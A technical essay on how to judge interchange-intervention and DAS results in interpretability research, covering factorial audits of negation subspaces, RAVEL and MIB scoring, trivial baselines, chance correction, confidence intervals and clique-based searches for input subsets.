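In Qwen3-8B, the subspace for claim polarity passes at the end of the claim (88.1%) but fails at the answer token (13.3%). Disrupting the subspace at the answer token still lowers the score by 37.5 points more than disrupting a random one. The model clearly uses something there, but Doan and colleagues rightly decline to call it claim polarity.

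The search for claim polarity may well have found relative polarity instead, which fits 80% of the training pairs but fails the "both polarities" and "assumption only" controls. The model seems to have combined the two polarities by that stage, since relative polarity scores 99.3% at the same position. This is an inference from the published numbers, and the scores for the separate controls would show whether it is correct.

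The identifying pairs for relative polarity rule out the two single polarities but not the source's answer. Doan and colleagues therefore tested it against fewer rivals than claim polarity, so the near-perfect scores for relative polarity don't show that they located it more precisely.

A well-chosen position can sometimes rule out a rival without special pairs. These models process text from left to right, so activations at the end of an assumption, before the claim appears, cannot carry the claim's polarity or the relative polarity. Doan and colleagues also looked for assumption polarity at this position and found it four layers earlier than at the end of the claim.

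One control used sources with the same polarity as the base but, where possible, a different event, to check that the subspaces don't simply carry a particular event. Swapping in claim polarity from these sources left Qwen3-8B 97.5% accurate. When the source had the opposite polarity, the model gave the counterfactual label 94.9% of the time.

None of the controls can rule out the wording itself as a rival. In the main data, every negative sentence contains "did not" and no affirmative sentence does, so polarity and wording always change together. Doan and colleagues therefore tested the same subspaces on five other wordings, including "failed to", which contains no negative word. The subspace for relative polarity kept a confirmatory IIA of at least 96.8% with every wording. The subspace for claim polarity scored lowest with "failed to", at 66.9% in Qwen3-8B and 59.9% in Phi-4 Mini. Qwen3-8B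 answered 99.8% of those prompts correctly, so the drop probably means the subspace is partly tied to the wording.

### The factorial audit

A factorial audit, which combines every option for one factor with every option for another, showed that the relative-polarity swap fails when the source is about two different events, a case the confirmatory IIA leaves out. All bases had an open gate. The source's gate was open or closed, and its relative polarity was the same as the base's or the opposite. The entries are the percentages of swaps that had the predicted effect, at the end of the claim and at the answer token.

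| Source's gate | Relative polarity | Base's answer should | Phi-4 Mini, claim | Phi-4 Mini, answer | Qwen3-8B, claim | Qwen3-8B, answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open | Same | Stay | 85.5 | 85.5 | 98.4 | 98.3 |
| Open | Opposite | Reverse | 99.6 | 99.6 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Closed | Same | Stay | 13.5 | 1.6 | 11.0 | 0.1 |
| Closed | Opposite | Reverse | 99.6 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 99.9 |

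In a pair of the kind that fails, the base has "John visited PlaceA" as both assumption and claim. The source has the same claim, but its assumption is "John visited PlaceB". All four sentences are affirmative, so the relative polarity is +1 in both inputs and the base's answer should remain "true" after the intervention. In Qwen3-8B at the answer token, the answer remains "true" for only one pair in a thousand.

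For that model and position, the two kinds of label-changing pair average 99.9%. Adding the label-preserving pairs with open sources lowers the average to 99.4%, and adding those with closed sources, which score 0.1%, lowers it to 74.6%. The audit therefore needs its label-preserving pairs, even though an intervention that does nothing would average 50% with them included.

The training data help explain the failure. One fifth of the training pairs for relative polarity combined a closed source with the opposite relative polarity, and none combined a closed source with the same one. A subspace that reversed the answer for every closed source would therefore have fitted all the training pairs. Doan and colleagues also think the model might compute relative polarity only for matching events, or represent it differently when nothing matches. Retraining with the missing pairs would help distinguish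 between these explanations.

A related test swapped two subspaces at once. The base's gate was closed, one source supplied an open gate, and another source, whose gate was also closed, supplied the relative polarity. Swapping both subspaces produced the predicted "true" or "false" in 62.8% to 98.5% of cases, depending on the model and the answer, while neither swap alone did so in more than 12.5% of cases. This is good evidence that the two subspaces interact.

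However, opening the gate alone should produce the answer that fits the base's relative polarity. If the base and the second source had agreed on relative polarity in half of the pairs, opening the gate alone would have been right nearly half the time. Its low score suggests that they almost always disagreed. In that case, an intervention that always reversed the base's relative polarity, regardless of the source, would also have passed. Doan and colleagues say that relative polarity taken from a closed source may not keep its meaning once the gate opens.

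### RAVEL's two scores

RAVEL similarly separates changes that should occur from changes that should not. Its Cause score measures whether an intervention changes the swapped attribute, and its Iso score measures whether the other attributes stay the same. The pairs used for the Iso score resemble closed-gate pairs, because the question makes the swapped variable irrelevant to the answer.

Huang and colleagues' detailed results show why the average of the two is not enough. The table compares ordinary DAS with their multi-task version, which also trains on pairs whose answer should stay the same. All scores are percentages.

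| Attribute | Test on | Method | Cause | Iso | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Country of a city | New cities | DAS | 83.8 | 30.1 | 57.0 |
| Country of a city | New cities | Multi-task DAS | 65.6 | 82.7 | 74.2 |
| Language of a city | New prompts | DAS | 54.0 | 27.7 | 40.9 |
| Language of a city | New prompts | Multi-task DAS | 20.0 | 90.3 | 55.2 |
| Past tense of a verb | New verbs | DAS | 92.0 | 11.9 | 52.0 |
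| Past tense of a verb | New verbs | Multi-task DAS | 1.2 | 88.4 | 44.8 |

For a city's country, the multi-task version is somewhat less successful at changing the answer but much better at leaving other answers alone. The result for language is less impressive, because although the average rises by 14 points, the swap now changes the language as intended in only one case in five. For the past tense, both averages are close to the 50% that doing nothing would score, because ordinary DAS changes almost everything about the verb and the multi-task version has almost no effect on the past tense.

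Huang and colleagues also found that larger subspaces generally raised the Cause score and lowered the Iso score, as one would expect if the extra dimensions also carry other attributes. The pattern was similar in the negation study, where Doan and colleagues varied the number of dimensions from 16 to 512 and the largest subspaces generally had the lowest confirmatory IIA.

The Cause score may include label-preserving pairs, because its formula counts any output that matches the source's value, even when the base has the same value. For Nobel laureates, when a method that selects individual neurons was used, the output matched the source's award year in 0.7% of pairs but the source's gender in 71.7%. Most laureates are men, so in many of the gender pairs the base and source may already have had the same gender. Anyone who uses the score should count such pairs first.

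Recent papers use the same two-part scheme. *SAEBench* (2025) applies it to sparse autoencoders, networks trained to re-express activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. It averages the two scores, as RAVEL does. *Can LLMs Faithfully Solve Ontology Engineering Tasks?* (2026) adapts the scores to the relations in ontologies, formal descriptions of kinds of things and how they relate. It first averages the scores of examples that share a prompt template, so a template with many examples doesn't dominate. *Bucketing the Good Apples* trains a subspace for a city's language, and samples pairs about language and pairs about the other five attributes at a ratio of 5 to 1.

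Papers name these scores differently. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) calls the score for leaving another attribute unchanged "disentangle" and the combined score "isolation", whereas Huang and colleagues call the combined score "Disentangle". The 2026 paper focuses on its "disentangle" score because it varies least between training runs. Under that definition, however, an intervention with no effect would get a perfect score, so the score needs to be read together with the Cause score.

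### What the controls cannot exclude

Doan and colleagues claim to distinguish between candidate interpretations at a given location, not to have recovered a unique variable. They can't exclude every representation that tracks the model's decision. The event match determines whether the answer is "undetermined", and when the gate is open, relative polarity determines whether the answer is "true" or "false". A subspace that carries a later stage of the decision could therefore behave like either variable.

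When the gate is closed, relative polarity has no effect on the answer, so the base's output can't show whether the model has computed relative polarity. More closed-gate bases would not help, because the hypothesis predicts "undetermined" for all of them.

The labels also depend on the limits of the causal model. It allows at most one assumption to match the claim, because with two matches, closing one gate would not determine the answer. It also requires the assumption and the claim to have the same subject, so it outputs "undetermined" when the assumption is "No one visited PlaceA" and the claim is "John visited PlaceA", although the correct answer is "false". Doan and colleagues list this case among their limitations, along with the simple grammar of their sentences and the small number of models.

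Finally, a swap can produce the right answer on every possible pair by a route that the network never normally uses. *Whose Effect Is It?* discusses an example of this in a toy network by Makelov and colleagues (2024). The network stores its input x in three activations as (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second activation plus the third. The first activation does not affect the output. The second would, but it is always zero, so the output normally depends only on the third.

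Now suppose that an investigator swaps only the part of the state that lies along the direction (1, 1, 0). If the base is 3 and the source is 5, the states differ by (2, 0, 2). The part of this difference along the chosen direction is (1, 1, 0), so the base's state changes from (3, 0, 3) to (4, 1, 3). The output is 2 × 1 + 3 = 5, exactly as if the swap had replaced the base's input with the source's. For any base b and source s, the output is

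$$2\cdot\frac{s-b}{2}+b=s$$

The swap leaves the third activation unchanged and affects the output only through the second, which is zero in every ordinary run. No choice of base and source can reveal this, because the output is correct for every pair. Comparing the swap with a copy of the whole state doesn't reveal it either, since both turn 3 into 5. Researchers disagree about how to interpret such cases, and a reply to Makelov and colleagues argues that the effects can still be meaningful.

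## Chance-level baselines

Whether an IIA of 65% is a good result depends on what a wrong hypothesis would score on the same pairs. Researchers can find out by repeating the test with an intervention that ignores the hypothesis being tested. Each such baseline rules out a different explanation for the 65%, so one is rarely enough.

### Why 1 divided by the number of answers is usually wrong

With k possible answers, random guessing succeeds 1/k of the time. But after a failed swap, the network's output is seldom random. More often, the network still gives its original answer to the base input. That answer and the counterfactual label both depend on the base input, so they may match far more or far less than 1/k of the time.

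In MIB, a randomly chosen subspace can score above or below 1/k, where k is the number of values the variable can take. The position of the correct option in the multiple-choice tasks has four values, so 1/k is 25%, but Muratore and Mathis measured 33% for a random subspace. The carry in two-digit addition has two values, so 1/k is 50%, but a random subspace scored 26%. The 31% that DAS averages for the carry in Gemma 2 2B is slightly above the score of a swap with almost no effect, although the 1/k standard would put it far below chance.

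### Doing nothing

The do-nothing score excludes the possibility that a result comes entirely from label-preserving pairs. MIB's own pairs show where the 33% comes from. Each of the three families of pair that Mueller and colleagues use for answer position has a fixed do-nothing score:

| Source differs from base in | Label | Doing nothing scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Position of the correct option | Another of the base's letters | 0% |
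| Option letters | The base's own answer | 100% |
| Both | Another of the base's letters | 0% |

The average is 33.3%, exactly what Muratore and Mathis got when they ran Gemma without any edit. So the 33% is the share of label-preserving pairs, if that share is weighted the same way as the score. MIB weights the three families equally. By simple count, only 35 of the 122 pairs left after filtering (29%) are label-preserving.

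The 26% for the carry has a similar origin. Half of the sources are random sums, and the other half always change the carry. If units digits are uniform, a sum has a carry 45% of the time, so a random source has the same carry as the base in 0.45² + 0.55² = 50.5% of pairs. Over the whole set, about 25% of pairs are label-preserving. (One sentence in Mueller and colleagues describes the second half as leaving the carry unchanged, but their example, 17 + 75 with 11 + 71, changes it, and so does the description in their appendix.)

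In MIB's version of RAVEL, half of the base prompts ask about an attribute other than the swapped one, so an intervention that changes nothing scores at least 50%. Random subspaces scored 50% to 51% for a city's country, 55% to 57% for its language and 61% to 62% for its continent. The continent scores are probably higher because there are so few continents. If the random swaps had no effect, these scores imply that base and source shared a continent in a little under a quarter of the pairs that asked about it.

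Doing nothing can even be the best available intervention. MIB also includes indirect object identification, in which GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. One hypothesised variable is the position of the repeated name and another is its identity. The causal model predicts how strongly the network prefers the right name to the repeated one, measured as a difference between their raw scores:

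$$0.048+2.005\,P+0.768\,T$$

P is normally 1 and becomes −1 if the swap reverses the position. T works the same way for identity. Without a swap, the difference is 2.82. Reversing the position lowers it to −1.19, so the answer should change, but reversing the identity lowers it only to 1.29, so the answer should stay the same. Muratore and Mathis found that making no swap therefore scores 100% for identity, compared with 98.8% for their reproduction of DAS.

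The benchmark avoids this problem by scoring the squared error in the predicted difference. For identity, doing nothing has an error of 5.39, a random subspace 3.69 and a swap of the full activation vector 2.82. The published error for DAS is 2.08, which is better than the full-vector swap, but Muratore and Mathis got 2.93 when they reran it, which is slightly worse.

### Constant answers and copied answers

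A swap may push the network towards one answer regardless of the inputs. To rule this out, the investigator should compare the network's accuracy after the swap with the accuracy of always giving the most frequent label. That label should be the most frequent among the counterfactual labels of the test pairs, since the correct answers for the base inputs may be distributed differently. If the counterfactual labels are evenly spread over k answers, this baseline is 1/k.

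When the output is a number, hardly any label occurs often, but a swap that always sets the variable to the same value could still succeed on many pairs. For example, a swap that always removes the carry in MIB's addition task would succeed whenever the source has no carry, which is 55% of the random pairs and about 45% of the others, or about 50% overall.

Copying the source's answer scores about the same. In the example above, the base is 17 + 75 = 92, and without the carry the label is 82. The source, 11 + 71, also sums to 82. In MIB's other printed example of this kind, the label and the source's sum are both 81. The table gives approximate scores for a network that adds perfectly, assuming that all the carry-changing pairs resemble these two.

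| Wrong intervention | Carry-changing pairs | Random pairs | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | 0% | 50% | 25% |
| Always remove the carry | 45% | 55% | 50% |
| Copy the source's answer | 100% | About 1% | About 50% |

The stronger rivals would thus score twice the measured floor of 26%. This matters for Llama 3.1 8B, where DAS averages 54% across layers and reaches 65% at the best one. Mueller and colleagues report that swaps seemed to locate the carry in the middle layers when every source changed it, but failed completely with random sources. They think the swapped activations encoded the tens digit of the answer, which changes together with the carry in the first kind of pair. They describe the Llama results as only faint signs of success, which the table supports.

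### Swapping the full activation vector

A learned subspace is supposed to separate the hypothesised variable from everything else at its location. Replacing the whole vector at that location tests whether the separation matters. If this scores as well as replacing only the subspace on the same pairs, those pairs provide no evidence that the subspace has isolated anything.

Muratore and Mathis measured the random-subspace scores in the next table and quoted the other two columns from Mueller and colleagues. Each entry is the mean IIA over the layers, with the best layer in parentheses.

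| Variable and network | Random subspace | Full vector | DAS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer position, Gemma 2 2B | 33 (33) | 44 (77) | 77 (93) |
| Answer position, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 33 (33) | 49 (99) | 78 (100) |
| Answer letter, Gemma 2 2B | 19 (28) | 61 (100) | 95 (97) |
| Answer letter, Llama 3.1 8B | 16 (31) | 77 (100) | 94 (100) |
| Carry, Gemma 2 2B | 26 (26) | 29 (35) | 31 (35) |
| Carry, Llama 3.1 8B | 26 (26) | 35 (45) | 54 (65) |
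| Continent, Gemma 2 2B | 61 (62) | 48 (62) | 75 (85) |
| Country, Gemma 2 2B | 50 (51) | 49 (57) | 57 (67) |

The rows for answer position and letter come from the simple colour questions. The carry scores differ between published versions. Muratore and Mathis quote the latest preprint, whose scores they could reproduce with the released code. It differs from the conference version only in the arithmetic column.

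For the answer letter, swapping the full vector scores 99% to 100% at the best layer in every network and on both multiple-choice tasks, always matching or beating DAS at its best layer. A score this high is inevitable because the label is the source's own answer, and the last layer at the last token holds everything the network needs to produce it. A high best-layer score for this variable is therefore almost useless for judging a method. The average over layers is more informative. In Gemma, it is 95% for DAS and 61% for the full vector, so in many layers DAS can separate the answer from other information that the full swap carries over.

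A successful full swap doesn't always count against the hypothesis. For answer position in Qwen, the full swap reaches 99%, even though two thirds of the score comes from pairs on which copying the source's letter usually fails. This is probably because, at one token and layer, the position is the only thing in the vector that affects the answer. If so, the location is right and a smaller subspace isn't needed.

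The wording of the prompts can also let a full-vector swap score perfectly. When Muratore and Mathis relabelled the options a to d in both inputs, the full vector and every learned subspace scored 100%. The counterfactual label is then always the source's own answer, as in the position-only pairs.

### A random subspace of the same size

A rank-matched random subspace rules out the explanation that swapping any set of directions of that size would have the same effect. How much this baseline adds to the do-nothing score depends on the subspace's size. A random r-dimensional subspace of a layer with d dimensions contains, on average, a fraction r/d of the squared difference between two activation vectors. For answer position and the carry, MIB's DAS uses 16 dimensions. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 activations per layer, so a random swap of that size transfers about 0.7% of the squared difference and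 usually leaves the answer unchanged. This is why the random scores match the shares of label-preserving pairs so closely.

For the answer letter, DAS uses a subspace with half of all dimensions. Making no intervention should score close to zero, since it succeeds only if the base and source happen to have the same answer letter. But random subspaces of that size averaged between 7% and 19% across layers, depending on the network and task, and reached 31% at the best layer. A random subspace with half the dimensions can evidently carry enough of the source's answer to change the output.

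On RAVEL, a random subspace is surprisingly hard to beat. Mueller and colleagues tested a method that selects features from a sparse autoencoder. In Gemma, it averages an IIA of 49% for country and 53% for language, slightly below the 50% and 55% of a random subspace. Intervening on the full vector also scores lower on average than the random subspace, because it changes attributes that should stay the same. Without this baseline, readers could easily mistake an IIA of around 50% for partial success.

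A random subspace isn't trained, so it can't show how well a search would do if the network contained no variable to find.

### The same search on an untrained network

An investigator can test the search itself by training a new alignment on a network with the same architecture but random weights, using the same pairs, labels and number of steps. The network has learned nothing, so the alignment's score comes from the architecture, the pairs and the search. Wu and colleagues got a baseline of this kind in the price task, where random weights gave an IIA of up to 0.69.

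A gap between the trained and untrained networks can still be misleading, because it can appear even if neither alignment has any effect. Suppose a task has two answers and the counterfactual label matches the base label in 75% of pairs (q = 0.75). Without a swap, a trained network that answers every base input correctly scores 75%. An untrained network that is right half of the time, on label-preserving and label-changing pairs alike, scores 50%, which leaves a 25-point gap. The comparison should either use each network's improvement over its own no-swap score, or include only label-changing pairs and report both networks' base answers.

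A related problem came up earlier in probing research. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained probes to predict it. The labels had nothing to do with language, so a probe could succeed only by memorising them. Hewitt and Liang proposed judging a probe by how much more accurate it is on the real task than on this control task, because a flexible probe can do well on both.

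The problem is more serious with flexible alignments. DAS only rotates the activations, but an alignment could use any invertible function. An untrained network that receives three digits x, y and z normally produces different activations for different inputs, so a powerful enough function could recover the digits from the activations and store x + y in one coordinate. After a swap, its inverse could compute the counterfactual label and produce activations that make the network output it. The untrained network would then score well even though the alignment did the addition.

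Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, unrestricted alignments can map any network to any algorithm. They also achieved 100% interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on indirect object identification with randomly initialised language models, which can't do the task. The baseline for alignments that flexible can therefore be as high as 100%.

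One response is to limit the alignment. Muratore and Mathis, citing this work, use only linear maps. That makes a high score more meaningful, but it rules out variables that a network may store non-linearly. Mueller and colleagues suggest non-linear storage as one reason their methods did poorly on the carry. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports that submissions with non-linear components scored substantially higher on MIB's causal-variable track. The new methods could have found variables that the linear ones missed, or they could have done more of the computation themselves. Running each method on an untrained network would help distinguish these explanations, and I think any non-linear alignment should come with that control.

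### Correcting for chance

A common way to combine a score with its baseline is

$$\text{corrected score}=\frac{\mathrm{IIA}-c}{1-c}$$

where c is the score of the strongest trivial rival on the same pairs. The formula follows from a simple assumption. Suppose the swap works as hypothesised on a share t of the pairs and behaves like the rival on the rest, where it succeeds at the rate c. Then IIA = t + (1 − t)c, and solving for t gives the corrected score. If the rival does nothing, c is q and the result is the lower bound on label-changing accuracy from the earlier section.

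The choice of c makes a large difference:

| Score to be corrected | Rival | c | Corrected score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carry, Llama, DAS at best layer, 65% | Random subspace | 26% | 53% |
| | Full vector at best layer | 45% | 36% |
| | Copying, estimated above | 50% | 30% |
| Position of the repeated name, GPT-2, DAS, 79.0% | Doing nothing | 33.3% | 69% |
| | Random subspace | 40.5% | 65% |
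| | Full vector | 77.2% | 8% |

Using the strongest rival as the baseline is cautious but not always right. For answer position in Qwen, the full-vector score of 99% leaves DAS only one percentage point to improve on, so a difference of a single pair could move the corrected score from 100% to well below zero. As argued above, the full swap probably succeeds there because the location is correct. It makes more sense to report both scores and say that the pairs can't establish a smaller subspace.

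The correction also fails when the swap damages answers it should leave alone. Ordinary DAS averaged 57.0% for a city's country in RAVEL. The correction lowers this to 14%, and a reader can't tell from that score that the swap usually makes the intended change.

Sometimes even a perfect alignment couldn't reach 100%, because the network makes mistakes. An investigator can then replace the 1 in the denominator with a measured ceiling u:

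$$\frac{\mathrm{IIA}-c}{u-c}$$

With a baseline of 50%, an IIA of 80% rescales to 86% if the ceiling is 85%, instead of 60% if the ceiling is 100%. Mueller and colleagues use the same rescaling to score circuits, with the fully disabled network at 0 and the intact network at 1.

Ordinary task accuracy is an unreliable ceiling because a swap can give the expected output on pairs where the network would otherwise be wrong. Alpaca answered 85% of the price prompts correctly, but the best IIA for Left Boundary was 90%, so the corrected score would be above 100% for any baseline below 85%. With a measured ceiling, the network's errors also don't count against the hypothesis. This is reasonable for a hypothesis about where a variable is, but not when the hypothesis is that the network follows the algorithm exactly.

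### Choosing the best layer

Investigators usually test many layers and token positions and report the best result, so the baseline needs to be selected in the same way. On the colour questions, a random subspace for the answer letter in Llama averages 16% over the layers but scores 31% at its best layer. Comparing DAS's best layer with the random subspace's average would overstate the gain by 15 points. Even the averages involve some selection, since MIB takes the best token position at each layer before averaging.

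For answer position, the random subspace scores 33% both on average and at the best layer. When swaps have no effect, every location gives the same outputs, so picking the best location doesn't raise the score. But if swaps scramble the answers, scores vary by chance, and picking the best location favors a lucky one. Suppose there are 96 locations, as in Llama with 32 layers and three token positions, and each swap produces one of four answers at random. With 122 test pairs, each location's expected score is 25%, with a standard error of about 4 points. If the results are independent, the best of the 96 will average about 35%.

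Choosing the location on validation pairs keeps lucky choices from inflating the scores of both the method and the baseline. Real differences between layers remain, so the random subspace and the full vector should still have their own best layers.

### Sampling error

The precision of a test depends on how many pairs can tell the hypothesis from its rival, and that may be a small part of the total. Against doing nothing, it is only about 20 of every 1,000 random pairs in the equality task with 100 symbols. With an accuracy of 50% on them, the standard error is

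$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{20}}=11\text{ points}$$

and the 95% interval is about 22 points either way. The overall IIA would be 99% if the label-preserving pairs all succeed, with an interval of only about 0.6 points either way. A reader who saw just that figure would think the measurement was very precise.

Measuring accuracy on label-changing pairs to within 5 percentage points requires about 384 such pairs. If 2% of random pairs change the label, getting that many means drawing about 19,000 random pairs.

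Small numbers of pairs limit MIB in the same way. In Muratore and Mathis's retraining, DAS scored 91.7% on Gemma's test for answer position, which has 122 pairs. If those pairs are treated as independent, the score has a 95% interval of about 5 points either way. Muratore and Mathis's own method scored 90.2%, so the test can't rank the two with any confidence. The standard deviations they report, around half a point to one point, measure how much the score varies between training runs on the same test pairs and exclude the error from having so few pairs.

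A perfect score also has a confidence interval. All 50 position-only pairs succeeded, but a true failure rate of up to about 6% would still produce that result at least one time in 20.

### Intervals for tests that change as they run

These calculations assume that the investigator fixes the number of pairs in advance and draws them independently. In practice, people check results as they arrive, stop when the score looks good enough, or look for more pairs like those that failed. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) gives intervals that remain valid in all these cases.

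The method starts by stating the distribution of inputs and interventions that the claim is about. The quantity of interest is the mean of a score between 0 and 1 over that distribution, and IIA is one example. For n pairs fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that the measured mean is within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the true one with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 pairs and 95% confidence, this is 4.3 points.

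An investigator who checks after every pair has many chances to stop at a lucky moment. Asiaee's simplest solution divides the permitted error δ among all possible stopping points, with the nth receiving

$$\delta_n=\frac{6\delta}{\pi^2n^2}$$

These amounts add up to δ, so with 95% confidence all the intervals contain the true mean at once. This guarantee requires wider intervals, which extend 9.5 points either way at 1,000 pairs.

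Adaptive sampling needs a further step, because a plain average over deliberately chosen pairs estimates the wrong quantity. Asiaee draws each intervention from a mixture of the stated distribution Π and a second distribution that concentrates on suspected failures:

$$q_t=(1-\alpha)\,\Pi+\alpha\,\tilde q_t$$

The investigator may revise the second distribution after each result, but must choose it before seeing the next score. Each score then receives the weight Π/q, the intervention's probability under the stated distribution Π divided by its probability under the mixture q. Interventions therefore count for more if the mixture draws them less often than Π does, and for less if it draws them more often. Because the mixture draws from Π with probability 1 − α, no weight exceeds 1/(1 − α).

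For example, in the equality task with 100 symbols, a random source has w = x only 1% of the time. If the second distribution always chooses such a source and α is one half, about half of the sources have w = x, each with a weight of 0.02, and the others have a weight of 2. In 1,000 pairs, about 505 are then label-changing instead of 20, and the 95% interval for the accuracy on them shrinks from ±22 points to ±4. The weighted average still estimates the IIA for random sources, but the larger weights double the width of its guaranteed interval.

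Hoeffding intervals are wide because they allow for the greatest possible variation in the scores. Asiaee therefore also uses betting intervals. For each candidate value m of the true mean, a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on each new score at odds that would be fair if m were correct. If m is correct, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. The interval contains every m for which the gambler has not reached 20 units. When the scores vary little, the interval excludes wrong values of m after fewer scores.

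Asiaee compared a small network that recognises handwritten digits with a reduced version that kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer. Betting intervals certified at least 90% agreement after 64 trials, while Hoeffding intervals needed 1,141. Adaptive sampling raised the number of trials needed with betting intervals from 64 to 131, since it is better at finding failures than at confirming a score that is already high.

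Reporting the best of K tested locations requires another adjustment. Asiaee's simplest option gives each location an error allowance of δ/K. For 96 locations and 1,000 pairs fixed in advance, the interval widens from ±4.3 to ±6.4 percentage points.

None of this corrects a poor choice of score. In the equality task, a swap that does nothing has an IIA of 98%, and with enough pairs the method would certify that its IIA is above 95%. It is better to test the difference in score between the swap and the strongest trivial baseline. Asiaee runs two explanations on the same inputs and interventions and computes an interval for the mean difference in their scores. If the second explanation is the trivial baseline, every pair on which both succeed contributes zero, and the swap passes only if the whole interval is above zero.

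## How the choice of inputs limits the conclusion

An IIA describes only the inputs from which the investigator drew the pairs, however narrow its confidence interval. It is also an average, so it can combine inputs on which the hypothesis always holds with inputs on which it fails.

*Bucketing the Good Apples* includes an example small enough to check by hand. The network is GPT-2 small, trained to judge whether "(A and B) or C" is true, where A, B and C are comparisons between tokens in the prompt and each is true half of the time. The hypothesised variable is the final answer. At one location before the end of the prompt, DAS found a subspace for this variable with an IIA of about 78%.

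Further tests suggested that this subspace carries only C. If so, the output after a swap is "true" when A and B are both true in the base and equals the source's C otherwise, while the label is the source's own answer.

| A and B in the base | A and B in the source | Share of pairs | Output | Label | Success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not both true | Not both true | 9/16 | Source's C | Source's C | 100% |
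| Not both true | Both true | 3/16 | Source's C | True | 50% |
| Both true | Not both true | 3/16 | True | Source's C | 50% |
| Both true | Both true | 1/16 | True | True | 100% |

The average is 13/16, or 81%, close to the measured 78%. An investigator whose inputs never had A and B both true would have measured 100% and concluded that the subspace carries the answer. That conclusion would be correct for those inputs, because their answer is always C, but not for the remaining quarter.

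### The first searches for subsets

The two earliest studies with interchange interventions looked for the inputs on which a hypothesis holds. In the 2020 study, Geiger and colleagues built MoNLI, a dataset of 2,678 sentence pairs in which the second sentence replaces one word of the first with a more general or more specific one. For example, "The three children are not holding plants" entails "The three children are not holding flowers", but not vice versa. Removing "not" from both sentences reverses the direction of entailment.

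The causal model stores the relation between the two words and reverses it if the sentences contain "not". Swapping in the opposite relation should therefore reverse BERT's answer, and swapping in the same relation should leave it unchanged.

To find where this held, they treated each input as a point in a graph and linked two inputs if the swap gave the counterfactual label in both directions. Within a clique, which is a set of inputs that are all linked to each other, the network matches the causal model on every pair.

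Building the graph for all 36 candidate locations would have taken almost 300 million swaps, so Geiger and colleagues first ran a random sample at each location. They then ran the full set only at the location whose partial graph showed the most clustering, which was in BERT's third layer, at the replaced word in the second sentence.

Finding the largest clique in a graph is computationally hard, so the researchers used a shortcut. A program removed the inputs with the fewest answer-changing links until every remaining input had at least a set number of them, then removed the inputs with the fewest links of any kind until only a clique was left. They found four separate cliques of 98, 63, 47 and 37 inputs, which together make up 9% of the dataset. The largest contains only 13 of the dataset's 69 more specific words, so it covers a group of related meanings and is not a random sample of MoNLI.

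For comparison, they calculated what would happen if swaps randomised the answer. In a graph of n inputs where each link exists with probability one half, the expected number of cliques of size k is

$$\binom{n}{k}\,2^{-\binom{k}{2}}$$

With 2,678 inputs, this is below 10⁻⁸ for every k above 20. The comparison overestimates how often links would arise by chance, because a link requires two successful swaps, and random answers would produce both only a quarter of the time.

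A swap that does nothing is a more serious alternative explanation than a swap that randomises the answer. MoNLI contains each sentence pair in both orders, so each word relation holds in exactly half of its inputs. An ineffective swap would succeed between any two correctly answered inputs with the same relation, which gives a clique of up to 1,339 inputs, far larger than the 98 that Geiger and colleagues found. They excluded such cliques by accepting only subsets that contain both relations, because some swaps within those subsets must change the answer.

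### Cliques in harder sentences

Geiger and colleagues (2021) made this condition part of their measure. They call a pair successful if the swap gives the counterfactual label, and impactful if the pair is label-changing. Their score is the size of the largest clique that contains at least one impactful pair, as a share of 1,000 inputs that the network answers correctly.

The inputs came from MQNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs built from templates with several quantifiers, negations and modifiers, such as "Every silly professor sells not every book". Each causal model stores the relation between one pair of matching phrases, such as the object noun phrases "odd idea" in the first sentence and "idea" in the second. Geiger and colleagues compared BERT, which reached 88.5% accuracy on the test set, with an LSTM, an older type of network, which reached 46.3%.

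| Relation stored | Largest clique, BERT | Largest clique, LSTM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Object noun phrase | 38.3% | 0.7% |
| Negation | 21.4% | 0.7% |
| Object adjective | 14.1% | 0.9% |
| Subject noun phrase | 6.7% | 1.0% |
| Subject noun | 5.5% | 1.2% |

Each entry is the best result among the locations searched (dozens for BERT). The largest clique, with 383 inputs, came from BERT's fourth layer at the object adjective of the first sentence.

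They also tried similar causal models. The object noun phrase variable depends on four words, an adjective and a noun from each sentence. Leaving out one or two of these words gave cliques of 8.8% to 33.8%, and adding another word gave 12.0% to 37.2%. These were all smaller than the original model's 38.3%, but the largest, from adding the subject noun of the first sentence, was only 11 inputs smaller. The clique sizes therefore give little reason to prefer one of these two hypotheses to the other.

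Label-changing swaps had high success rates at only a few locations, but probes could decode the relation between the noun phrases at nearly every location.

Requiring only one label-changing pair is a weak test, as logical "and" shows. Suppose 1,000 inputs are spread evenly over the four combinations of X and Y, and the hypothesised variable is X. Take all 250 inputs with (0,0), one with (0,1) and one with (1,0). Among these 252 inputs, the only swap that changes the label has (0,1) as the base and (1,0) as the source. A location where that swap worked and every other swap did nothing would have a clique covering a quarter of the inputs. The LSTM's tiny cliques suggest that such accidents were rare in MQNLI. Still, readers need to know both how large a clique is and how many of its swaps change the label.

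Clique size also depends heavily on how failures are distributed. Suppose 90% of all pairs among 1,000 inputs are linked. If the missing links are scattered at random, the largest clique will rarely exceed 70 inputs. If the missing links all involve the same few inputs, the largest clique can contain about 949. The average success is the same in both cases, but only the second has a large set of inputs where the hypothesis holds for every pair.

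### Different causal models for different inputs

Pîslar and colleagues consider the early measure too rigid, because one failed swap excludes an input. They allow some failures and let different inputs follow different causal models. For example, a network might add x and y first when x is small, and y and z first when x is larger. A combined causal model divides the inputs into groups and uses one of the simple models for each group. For inputs that fit none of these models, it uses the trivial model, which stores only the final answer.

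The division comes from the results of the swaps:

1. For each causal model, give every pair of inputs a weight of 0, 0.5 or 1, according to how many of the two swaps between them succeed.
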